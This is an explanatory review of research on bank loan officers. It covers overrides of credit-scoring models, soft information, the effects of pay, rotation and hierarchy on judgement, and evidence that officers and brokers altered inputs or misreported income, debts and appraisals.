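In *Making Sense of Soft Information* (2018), Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman studied a US credit union with about $1.6 billion in assets. Its guidelines recommended rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or debt payments above 45% of income. Officers could override the guidelines but had to explain why in an internal system, which staff also used for notes on their dealings with customers. One officer said they looked for people who admitted their past mistakes with credit rather than blaming their previous bank. Campbell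 and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Iyer and co-authors as evidence that default depends largely on complex human behaviour, not just on a borrower's finances.

To measure soft information, the researchers counted words about family, friends, work, education and feelings in the notes from the 45 days before each loan, along with phrases such as "I think" that signal a judgement. These made up 5.5% of the words on average. Across 49,680 loans made between 2005 and 2008, a higher share was associated with fewer write-offs and fewer defaults, both at the credit union and elsewhere.

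In some circumstances, however, soft information was associated with worse loans. The credit union wrote off 2.2% of the loans in the sample. Just before a weekend, a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information raised the write-off rate by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with using no soft information. When the officer had once worked in sales, the increase was about 0.7 points. Campbell and colleagues suggest that former salespeople pay more attention to good news about a customer. Soft information also had a worse effect when the officer and the borrower were both men than when they were both women or of different genders.

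The officers probably didn't notice their mistakes, since they gave soft information about the same weight in these circumstances as in others and didn't charge higher interest to make up for the extra risk. They had no similar trouble with credit scores and debt ratios. Longer experience at the credit union reduced the mistakes that officers made when busy or distracted, but not those linked to a sales background or to shared gender. The harm was also smaller when the approving officer had written most of the notes rather than relying on colleagues' notes.

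Counting words is a crude measure because "family" counts the same whether a borrower's family is helping him or suing him. Officers also chose what to write. Their bonus depended partly on how well they explained their decisions but not on whether the loans were repaid, so an officer with a weak case had a reason to write more. The researchers had to leave out 34,821 loans without notes, and they included many loans that the guidelines would have approved anyway. The study is therefore better evidence about how officers interpret soft information than about overrides. The results generally held for call-centre officers, who received applications at random and so couldn't choose their borrowers, but that sample was much smaller.

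### A lender where most approvals were overrides

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing overrides, because the Zhejiang company recorded its model's recommendation for every loan. They analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The company assigns cases at random, so officers could not pick the easy cases.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
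| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers lent more, at lower rates and for longer. In a quarter of cases, their credit limit was at least five times the model's. The model had recommended rejecting about 61% of these borrowers, so most of the loans were low-side overrides. By the San Francisco Fed's reasoning, overrides this frequent suggest the model no longer suited the company's policy. That is plausible, since the company had brought officers back partly to reach clients the model served badly.

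Profit per loan was 8.6% higher under the officers' terms than the estimated profit under the model's terms. This comes to about CNY 19 million across the sample, or CNY 800,000 per officer, before deducting the officers' pay. The gain averaged only 0.209% of the amount lent and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. It ranged from −23.6% to +11.4% after the researchers capped extreme values. Officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

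### How much of the gain comes from larger loans

The officers raised credit limits by 27% on average but profits by only 8.6%, so they appear to have earned less on each yuan of credit. The calculation values repayments using the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other. If the company pays more than that for funding, the extra lending earned less than calculated.

Differences in loan size alone account for about 37% of the variation in officers' gains. Adding the interest rate, the term and whether the model had recommended rejection raises this to only 42%. Gains are 1.75 percentage points higher on loans that the model had rejected, but this difference disappears after controlling for loan size, rate and term.

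Loan size matters so much partly because of how Chen and colleagues estimate profit under the model's terms. Borrowers chose how much of their credit line to draw, and the researchers assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much. In their example, the model recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company made CNY 5,933. The researchers assume he would have drawn only CNY 50,000 under the model's limit, for a profit of CNY 3,491. They therefore credit the officer with a gain of CNY 2,442, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

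But if the borrower had drawn the full CNY 100,000 under the model's limit, the company would have made twice CNY 3,491, or CNY 6,982, at the model's higher rate. In that case, the officer lost the company CNY 1,049, or about 1% of the amount lent.

The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more, almost in proportion. But officers may give higher limits to people who have said they need more money, in which case the limit depends on how much they plan to borrow. The researchers repeated their analysis of when officers do well or badly, assuming instead that people draw the same amount whenever the model's limit allows it. They don't report the average gain under that assumption, so the study doesn't show whether officers' decisions would still produce one.

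### Defaults and missing rejections

Chen and colleagues also assume that a borrower would have been just as likely to default under the model's terms. A smaller loan might have been easier to repay, while a higher interest rate would have made repayment harder. About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defines as being more than ten days late at some point. Excluding these loans makes little difference to the main findings about when officers do well or badly.

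This assumption causes a bigger problem for the 61% of loans that the model would have rejected. If an officer approves such a borrower and he defaults, the natural comparison is with not lending to him. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the company would have lent the model's suggested amount to someone else at the average interest rate, and that this person would have repaid exactly as the actual borrower did. A bad approval therefore counts against the officer only to the extent that the officer lent more than the model suggested or charged less than the average rate. The study is much better evidence about the terms officers set than about their decisions to approve.

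The company eventually recovers the principal on nearly all its loans, which limits its losses from bad approvals. Its collectors visit borrowers, contact their relatives and business partners, and go to court if necessary. China also doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. Approving a doubtful borrower would cost more at a lender without these collection methods.

Applicants whom the officers refused are missing from the data because Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping their information. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter, since the company told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves. If so, the officer and the model agreed on nearly all the missing cases. That addresses high-side overrides but not low-side ones. Officers in the sample overturned about 11,300 of the model's rejections, but the total number of rejections is unknown. If it was 15,000,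 the officers overturned three-quarters of them and can hardly have been selective, whereas if it was 60,000, they overturned fewer than one in five.

### When officers gained or lost money

The table shows how much the officers' gain rose or fell in different circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent. The average gain was about 0.2 points.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
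|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's comment is among the longest quarter | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions support from family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
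| Customer officer works in a remote province | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for information the model has already used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer decides at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

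Officers did better when their comments contained soft information. In one case, an officer noted that the borrower's debts had risen because of renovations to the family homestead, and that the work was finished. In another, the borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The model had data on the debts but presumably not on the reason they rose or the daughters' willingness to help.

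The harm from a shared home province was far larger than the benefit from any of these comments. Any advantage officers had from knowing more about these borrowers was evidently smaller than the harm from being lenient. Random assignment makes this one of the more convincing results, but borrowers from the officers' home provinces may differ from other borrowers, and the analysis doesn't compare people from the same province who were assigned different officers.

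Pressure to approve loans also reduced profits. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers did worse on days when they had fallen behind. Officers were also supposed to check on the customer officers, but travel was harder in remote provinces, so the applications they received there may have been less reliable.

The evidence on distrust of the model is weaker. One officer told the researchers that officers with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model. Asking again for documents that the model has already processed may well show the same attitude, but its effect loses statistical significance when the analysis includes all 12 circumstances together. The largest effect in the table, for borrowers with other loans, is a poor measure of distrust. The researchers reason that the model handles such complex cases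 better, so an officer who still changes its terms must trust it too little. But these borrowers may simply repay less well, and poor repayment costs more if the officer has lent more than the model advised.

The losses at peak hours and around holidays fit Campbell and colleagues' finding that busy or distracted officers misread soft information. These losses are fairly small, and they disappear, along with three of the five benefits of soft information, if borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's terms whenever its limit allowed. The losses from home ties, remote areas and falling behind remain. The study's evidence that agency problems worsen officers' decisions is therefore firmer than its evidence that soft information improves them.

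Together, the 12 circumstances, the month, the industry and the individual officer explain only about 3% of the variation in gains. The circumstances can help a lender design its process, but they barely help predict whether a particular override will make money.

### The change in officer evaluation in July 2024

Before 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. From that date, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Officers' knowledge of family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and home ties and remote areas did much less damage, as one would expect if officers had started to use their information for the company's benefit. The change also fits research on pay for volume. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*,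 by Agarwal and Ben-David, found that such pay led officers to overlook unfavourable soft information.

Other problems got worse. Falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because half of officers' evaluation still depended on the number of approvals. So did asking for information the model had already used and making decisions at peak hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who are responsible for loan quality rely less on the model and find the decisions more tiring.

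The new evaluation may not be the only cause. Around the same time, the company separated its loan-approval department from the one that brings in customers, which could also have reduced pressure to approve weak applications. Every officer came under the new policy at once, so there is no comparison group. The researchers also dropped loans that borrowers were still repaying, which probably removed more of the later loans and left a less typical sample. They report how the effect of each circumstance changed but not whether officers' average gain rose, so the study doesn't show whether the policy made the company more money.

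### When soft information justifies an override

The case for an override is strongest when the borrower has little credit history and the officer has learned something specific at first hand. Suppose a shopkeeper's income fell for four months, and the officer has seen that roadworks closed the street and have now ended. The roadworks explain why the recorded figures are a poor predictor of future income, and someone can check that explanation later. Even a specific reason deserves less weight if the officer comes from the borrower's home town or is short of a target.

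To learn whether its officers' reasons are good, a lender needs to record them before it knows how the loan turns out, along with the model's full recommendation and who collected the information. It should also record how much the borrower asked for, which would have helped settle the argument about loan size at the Zhejiang company. Officers should give separate reasons for approving the loan and for changing its terms. Otherwise, the lender may overlook an unnecessary discount because the loan was profitable, or think a poor choice of borrower was profitable because the loan was larger.

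The lender can then compare loans with similar scores and terms. Suppose low-scoring borrowers default at 5% when the officer cited family support and at 9% when the officer gave another reason. Family support then looks informative, and if the lender breaks even at a 7% default rate, the overrides that cite it are also profitable. To find out whether officers recognise family support reliably, the lender also needs outcomes for some refused applicants. A lender that is not allowed to keep rejected applications should at least count them, so that it knows how selective its officers are.

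Once a reason has proved reliable, the lender may be able to add it to the model. Chen and colleagues had assistants sort 2,000 of the officers' comments by topic, then trained a language model on those comments to sort the rest. A lender could use the same method to turn comments into data for its score. But officers might start mentioning family support whenever they wanted the model to approve someone. According to the Dutch economics magazine ESB, Mosk's dissertation shows that employees who lose decision-making authority use their information strategically to keep their influence. The lender would have to keep checking that borrowers with reported family support still repay more often.

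## Studies of how pay, rotation and review change loan officers' judgement

Officers at the Zhejiang company seemed to use soft information better once their evaluations depended on defaults, but the company changed the rules for everyone at once, so no officers remained under the old rules for comparison. Other studies have better comparisons. They don't count overrides, but they do measure the judgement behind them: how carefully officers read a file, how candidly they report what they know, and whether the people they approve repay.

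### Rewards for volume and penalties for default

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) paid 206 loan officers from Indian banks to review real applications for small business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid and could tie the officers' pay to repayment. In each session, officers reviewed six applications, four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for the session.

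| | Pay for good loans (baseline) | Penalty for bad loans | Pay for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves and the borrower repays | Rs 20 | Rs 50 | Rs 20 |
| Officer approves and the borrower defaults | 0 | −Rs 100 | Rs 20 |
| Officer declines | Rs 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of repayment above which approving pays | 50% | 67% | Any |

The last row follows from the payments. If p is the chance of repayment, an officer who cares only about money should approve a loan under the penalty scheme when 50p is more than 100(1 − p), which means when p is above two-thirds. Under volume pay, she should approve every application without reading it.

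Officers on volume pay approved about 79% of applications, compared with 71% under the baseline scheme, and read about as much of each file. Cole and colleagues think the officers kept up their effort because they were concerned for their reputations and careers. Even so, profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size.

Officers read more of each file under the penalty scheme, most clearly in sessions where they had to pay Rs 3 for each extra section. In those sessions they opened about one more section than the baseline average of four. They approved almost as many applications overall but were 11 percentage points less likely to approve one that ended in default. Profit per approved loan rose by about $150 to $175, or nearly 3% of the median loan. The penalty therefore made officers better at telling good applicants from bad ones, rather than just stricter.

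In those results, officers received their bonuses straight after the session. A real bank could not do this because defaults take months to appear. When the researchers delayed payment by 90 days, the penalty scheme lost its effect on effort, and officers opened about half a section fewer than under the baseline with immediate pay. A bank that pays for loan quality would probably benefit less than the main results suggest. Under volume pay, however, the loans officers approved were more profitable when payment was delayed.

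Volume pay also led officers to rate the same applicants as safer credit risks, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The ratings had no effect on officers' pay, and the researchers told them that nobody would review the ratings. Officers may have missed bad signs, wanted to justify approvals they had already decided on, or persuaded themselves that the applicants were safer. In any of these cases, a bank that checks its officers' approvals against their own ratings will underestimate the harm from volume pay. The reasons officers give for overrides could mislead a bank in the same way.

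The officers never met the applicants, so they had no soft information of their own. The experiment tested how well people read a file, which is closer to an underwriter's job than to the job of someone who has known a borrower for years. Differences between officers also affected effort more than pay did. Officers at the 75th percentile read 45% more sections than those at the 25th, while moving from the baseline to the penalty scheme raised reading by 23%. A lender may gain as much from choosing who reviews its loans as from changing how it pays reviewers.

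### Volume pay at an American bank

Agarwal and Ben-David studied officers who met their borrowers. In January 2005, a large US commercial bank changed the pay of about half the small business loan officers in its New England division. It cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus that depended mainly on the dollar amount they lent, and partly on the number of loans and the speed of decisions. The other officers kept a fixed salary. An officer's group depended on which of two old personnel systems held her records. Assignment was not random, but in 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers.

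The bank wanted its officers to find new customers, but they did not bring in more applications or better ones. They approved about 31% more loans from the applications they already had, and the average loan was 15% larger. In 17% of approvals, the officer granted more than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5% among officers on a fixed salary. Decision time fell by about three days, from around 40.

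Loans made under the bonus scheme were 1.2 percentage points more likely to default within a year than loans in the comparison group, which had a default rate of 4.3%. With the bonus, officers made 131 loans for every 100 they would have made on a fixed salary. Of those 131 loans, 5.5%, or about 7.2, defaulted, whereas about 4.3 of the 100 would have. If the original 100 were no riskier than before, the extra 31 loans defaulted at a rate of about 9%, roughly twice the usual rate. At the beginning of 2006, the bank's risk managers recommended ending the scheme, and the bank went back to fixed salaries.

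Nobody could have predicted the rise in defaults from the recorded facts. Approved borrowers in both groups had similar credit scores and paid similar interest rates. But officers used the information differently under the bonus scheme. On a fixed salary, an officer who rated an applicant one point riskier on the bank's ten-point scale was 2.4 percentage points less likely to approve the loan. Under the bonus scheme, the difference was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, while credit scores from outside the bank counted for nearly twice as much. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information when an applicant looked good on paper.

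This is a reasonable reading, but larger loans are also harder to repay. Even when loan officers were on fixed salaries, borrowers who received more than they had asked for were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default. Some of the damage may therefore have come from lending too much to people the bank would have accepted anyway.

The extra lending also made credit scores less useful. A default model built on the bank's 2004 loans still predicted defaults on loans made by officers on a fixed salary, but not on loans made by officers with the bonus. It failed mainly on loans that were larger than the borrower had requested or unusually large for that type of borrower, because the 2004 data included few such loans. The officers had not overruled the model, but their decisions about loan size had made it less reliable.

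The bank tried to prevent careless lending by withholding officers' bonuses if reviewers found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of their approvals. Such a review can check that the documents are in order, but it is unlikely to uncover doubts that an officer never wrote down.

Heider and Inderst's *Loan Prospecting* (2012) models a bank that has to pay loan officers both to find borrowers and to pass on soft information. These two goals conflict more as competition makes finding borrowers more important, and the bank may then do best to ignore soft information and approve loans on hard information alone. By that logic, a bank that decides to pay officers for volume should also reconsider how much discretion it gives them.

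### Rotation and candid reporting

An officer who knows that a loan is going badly may keep quiet. Reporting the problem would show that she notices such things, but it would also suggest that she was wrong to lend. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, tested whether officers become more candid when someone else is about to see the file.

Hertzberg and colleagues used records from a multinational bank in Argentina whose officers recommended loans to small and medium-sized companies and gave each company a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. Bank policy recommended that no officer keep the same company for more than three years, so officers could predict roughly when they would hand it over. In their 2008 working version, they compare these ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies at the same time, which separates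 changes in the officer's candour from changes in the company's finances.

During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' and worse at predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after accounting for other banks' ratings. A year later, shortly before a handover, the gap in default likelihood was 28 percentage points, so the officers had evidently known more than they reported.

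Computer-generated ratings based on the companies' accounts and payment records showed no such pattern. Officers also became more candid when the handover did not happen on time, so expecting a successor was enough to change their behaviour. With this better information, the bank's lending became more responsive to the officers' ratings and increased on average.

Career concerns help explain why the officers did not report bad news. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as great. A new officer's career did not suffer if she reported bad news in the first six months. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less to gain or lose from their reputations.

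An officer who has approved someone below the cutoff has the same reason to hide early signs of trouble. A lender that wants to know how its overrides are performing should not rely only on reports from the officers who made those decisions.

However, a successor can expose only what she can verify. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian public sector bank that also moved its officers after about three years. They looked at crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so the decision to lend rested mostly on soft information. The loans were due in full after exactly 12 months, so an officer in her third year knew that most of her new loans would fall due after she had left.

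Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting had a default rate 10% higher than earlier loans, and those made in the last month had a rate 22% higher, partly because officers chose borrowers less carefully. Loans made when an officer expected to leave did worse even if she ended up staying, so the handover cannot explain all of the difference. Yet officers near the end of a posting became less willing to lend to farmers with past defaults, which a successor could find in the bank's records.

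The two banks' experiences are compatible. Rotation makes officers more careful about anything a successor can check. But when lending decisions are based on impressions, rotation makes it hard to tell whether the officer who chose the borrower or the one who took over the loan is to blame, so both can put in less effort. A bank that lends on soft information may do better to leave an officer in place until her loans are due.

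### Personal responsibility and distance from the decision

Sharing responsibility within a group can similarly weaken it. In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority and made them more accountable for their decisions. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) studies one of these banks. Before the reform, a group of officers produced and approved each borrower's risk rating. Afterward, a single officer was responsible for it, and the ratings became a stronger predictor of interest rates and loan outcomes.

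Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this, since people work harder to find things out when they have the authority to act on them. But the same reform also let the bank blame officers for mistakes, which may also have made them work harder. Chinese banks faced new competition in those years too, and comparing loans before and after the reform cannot fully rule that out as a cause.

Even a diligent officer may have trouble passing on what she learns. Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined the credit files of large companies that had applied for loans, which recorded both the information the officer collected and how the approver used it. When the approver was further away in rank or location, the decision depended less on the officer's subjective assessments. Familiarity seems to help, since Qian and colleagues found that ratings were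 more closely related to loan outcomes when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer.

In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig used a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India to study the effects of making a branch more hierarchical. Branches that became more hierarchical lent less, offered more standardised loans and had worse repayment, but they performed better where corruption was common. Relying less on an officer's opinion is a loss only if that opinion is useful, so a rule that sends every override to a senior manager could have similarly mixed effects.

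### Scores as information and as a check on effort

A score can give reviewers new information. It can also change how they work, because their colleagues will see a figure that may differ from their own judgement. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a trial designed to separate these effects at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to tiny businesses.

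Loan officers there collect most of the information themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides on the loan. If they cannot agree, they send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager, who earns at least four times as much as a loan officer. The committee members' bonuses depend on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, regardless of who decided on them.

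The bank's new score estimated the risk of default using only facts and ratings already in the file. For four months in eight branches, a research assistant sat with the committee and randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures as the discussion began. The committee either decided without the score, saw the score from the start, or made an interim decision knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then revise the decision.

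Without the score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. The score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points, or about two-fifths, and roughly halved referrals to regional managers. With the score, committees also spent 16% longer (about 45 seconds) on each application, with most of the extra time going to the harder cases. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, put in less effort when they had a better algorithm. One possible reason for the difference is that the Colombian score estimated risk but did not recommend a decision, so committees had no recommendation to accept without thinking.

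Much of the effect came from merely expecting a score. At the interim stage, committees waiting for a score reached a decision 3.9 points more often than committees that would never see one, although both had the same information. The difference grew to 5.2 points after the first group saw the score, so about three-quarters of the improvement came beforehand. Committees almost never reversed an interim decision. The exact share that came from expecting a score is uncertain, since the gap between 3.9 and 5.2 could be due to chance. That share would probably be smaller if the score included new facts, such as payment records from other lenders.

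Paravisini and Schoar cannot say exactly why expecting a score mattered. Perhaps an officer is less likely to exaggerate a friend's prospects when a score is about to appear. Or committee members may be more willing to decide a difficult case because they can point to the score if the loan goes bad. A bank would prefer the first reason, because the second protects the committee whether or not it has judged well.

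Loans that committees considered with a score were about the same size as those considered without one and defaulted about as often, so the faster decisions do not appear to have been worse. The trial probably understates the effects of scores, because committees seem to have learned to work out the score for themselves. In the first month, they reached a decision 8 percentage points more often with a score than without. By the third month there was no difference, and by the fourth, committees were also deciding more of the cases that came without a score.

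To avoid this problem, Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with similar ones outside the trial. The branches with scores had fewer defaults and more profitable loans. The score predicted default no better than before, which suggests that committees made better use of the same information. This comparison is less reliable than the trial because the researchers did not choose the branches at random.

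The trial also provides little evidence about which applicants to accept, because officers had screened out weak applicants before the meeting, and committees without a score rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. The committees mostly adjusted loan amounts.

A lender that uses hybrid review could adopt the interim decision by having underwriters record a judgement before they see the score. This would show the lender what they thought independently, which it cannot learn if they see the recommendation first. The lender would need to watch for underwriters who start guessing the score instead of using what they know about the borrower.

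## Evidence that loan officers and brokers alter inputs to pass a cutoff

A loan officer who can guess an applicant's score can often change it too, because she enters some of the information it uses. She can do this even where overrides are banned. If the system rejects an applicant she wants to approve, she can enter a higher income or leave out a debt and score the application again.

Some changes to inputs are honest corrections, as when an officer who typed a monthly income of €1,900 changes it after seeing €1,950 on the payslip. She might also choose a favourable reading of the facts, such as the lower of two plausible card payments, or falsify the application by entering a figure she knows is wrong. Each favourable reading may be defensible, but if the system responds immediately, she can try different combinations until one passes. Five choices with two options each give 32 versions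 of the same application. Correcting errors makes a score more accurate, while falsifying inputs or picking whichever reading passes makes it less accurate.

### Signs of altered inputs

Researchers rarely know an applicant's true income or debts, so they look for unusual patterns near a cutoff. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, but charges them more.

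| Debt payments as a share of income | Loans | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 38–39% | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| 39–40% | 1,300 | 6.0% |
| 40–41% | 800 | 4.4% |
| 41–42% | 900 | 4.6% |

In this invented example, each row would normally have about 1,000 loans, but the row just inside the limit has 300 extra and the row just beyond it has 300 too few. This pattern is called *bunching*. The loans just inside the limit also default more often than expected. If 1,000 of them defaulted at the expected 4.2%, they would account for 42 of the 78 defaults. The other 36 would then come from the 300 extra loans, a default rate of 12%.

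Bunching can have innocent causes, such as borrowers paying off a card to get under the limit. In *The Cost of Consumer Collateral*, Collier, Ellis and Keys (2023) studied US federal disaster loans, which require households to put up their home as collateral if they borrow more than a certain amount. The median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid putting up their home, so many loans fall just below the threshold without anyone lying. Collateral also reduced defaults by 36%, so loans below the threshold would default more often even if no one altered the inputs. Bunching and worse repayment are therefore stronger evidence of altered inputs when researchers can also see how the figures changed.

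### A European bank that did not allow overrides

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) uses data from a major European bank. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), which covers 242,011 consumer loan applications made between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) using only hard information, and its system automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating. They averaged 1.83 scoring trials per application.

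The bank's official systems kept only the last trial, and officers generally didn't know that a separate risk-management system stored them all. One application for a €4,000 loan, made when the cutoff was 11, went through five trials in 13 minutes:

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
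| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer withdraws it |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The change in income may have been a correction, but it is hard to believe that about the debts.

Officers had a financial incentive to get applications approved. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on defaults. A successful application earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving a rating by one notch. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 because of worries about the economy but left officers' sales targets unchanged.

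After the cutoff became stricter, the extra trials shifted toward applications near the new cutoff. Officers scored applications with an initial rating of 12 an average of 1.9 times when that rating passed and 2.8 times once it failed. For applications with an initial rating of 15, which were now much further from passing, the average fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Among applications that failed the first trial, about 16% had passed by the last. The inputs that changed between trials were mostly income, costs, assets and debts, while credit bureau scores and account histories hardly changed.

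Berg and colleagues used defaults within 12 months to test whether officers were just correcting mistakes. If they were, loans with many trials should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating.

| Loans | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| All, before 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All, from 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 14 (the cutoff), before 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
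| Rated 11 (the cutoff), from 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap in default rates between loans with more and fewer trials was significant only at the cutoff. If it arose because complicated applications need more trials and are also riskier, it should appear at every rating. The first rating predicted default but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the new figures added no useful information. Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each trial and when they lowered the recorded debts or costs, which is easier than adding income because an unlisted debt needs no document.

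This is strong evidence that officers manipulated ratings, although default rates cannot show how often they lied rather than chose a favourable reading. The cutoff still stopped most applicants who initially failed it. The study also can't show whether the bank would have done better if it had allowed open overrides, since no officer had that option. In the 2020 version, Berg and colleagues estimate that officers' volume-based incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year.

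A bank could use the first rating instead of the last, but the first entries were probably reliable only because officers had no reason to alter them. If the first rating counted, officers would try to find inputs that produced the rating they wanted before entering anything. Requiring a second officer's approval has a similar problem. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that loan officers who needed this approval proposed inflated ratings for small businesses. The reviewers expected the inflation and partly reversed it, which suggests that they might also mark down an honest officer's ratings.

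### Brokers and misreported mortgage information

Brokers face even fewer consequences from a bad loan than a bank's own officers do. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, analysed 721,767 mortgages that a large US bank funded between 2004 and early 2008. The delinquency rate was about 14 percentage points higher for loans from independent brokers than for loans the bank originated itself. But recorded facts such as credit scores explained up to three-quarters of this gap, so most of it arose because brokers brought in visibly weaker borrowers and the bank accepted them.

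Recorded facts explained almost none of the 5 to 8 percentage point gap in delinquency rates between loans with full documentation and those with little or none. Borrowers who reported higher incomes were delinquent less often when the bank had verified the income, but more often when it hadn't. To estimate how much borrowers exaggerated their incomes, the researchers used the fully documented loans to predict income from credit score, age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood. Borrowers with low-documentation loans reported incomes 28.7% higher than predicted, on average.

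That estimate assumes that low-documentation borrowers did not earn more than similar borrowers who provided documents. The researchers excluded self-employed people, for whom this assumption is least plausible. The prediction explains only 7% of the variation in income, so it is a poor guide to any one borrower's income. Still, among low-documentation loans from brokers, an increase of one standard deviation in unexplained income was associated with a 4-point rise in delinquency. Most of that rise came through the loan terms, since people who reported higher incomes could borrow more.

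None of this shows that brokers invented the figures. Unexplained income was not significantly higher on brokered loans than on the bank's own. Griffin's (2020) survey of mortgage fraud research, *Ten Years of Evidence*, cites Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida, who found that borrowers were mainly responsible for misreported income, though banks were probably aware of it.

Reported assets show bunching like that in the invented table. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that many more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers than just below them. Borrowers just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, compared with an average delinquency rate of 20%. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

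Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for three kinds of misreporting in mortgages that lenders had sold to investors without a government agency's guarantee: a hidden second mortgage, a false claim that the owner would live in the home, and an inflated appraisal. About 48% of the loans had at least one, and these loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. In two-thirds of the cases with a hidden second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans, so it almost certainly knew about the second one.

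The 48% figure depends heavily on appraisals. According to Griffin, hidden second mortgages affected about 10% of such loans and false occupancy claims about 7%. In the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), three Federal Reserve economists criticised an early draft for counting an appraisal as misreported if it was more than 10% above a computer model's estimate, arguing that honest appraisals often differ from model estimates.

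But honest disagreement about a home's value should produce errors in both directions. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 45% of appraisals for home purchases exactly equalled the purchase price and almost none fell below it. Griffin adds that appraisal inflation and default rates both spiked at round loan-to-value ratios such as 80%, as expected if appraisers were helping loans meet a limit. He discloses that he has consulted on mortgage fraud cases and owns a firm involved in litigation against banks.

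Lenders also misreported loans they kept. Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that the records of these loans omitted more than 40% of second mortgages. So selling loans to investors cannot be the only reason for misreporting.

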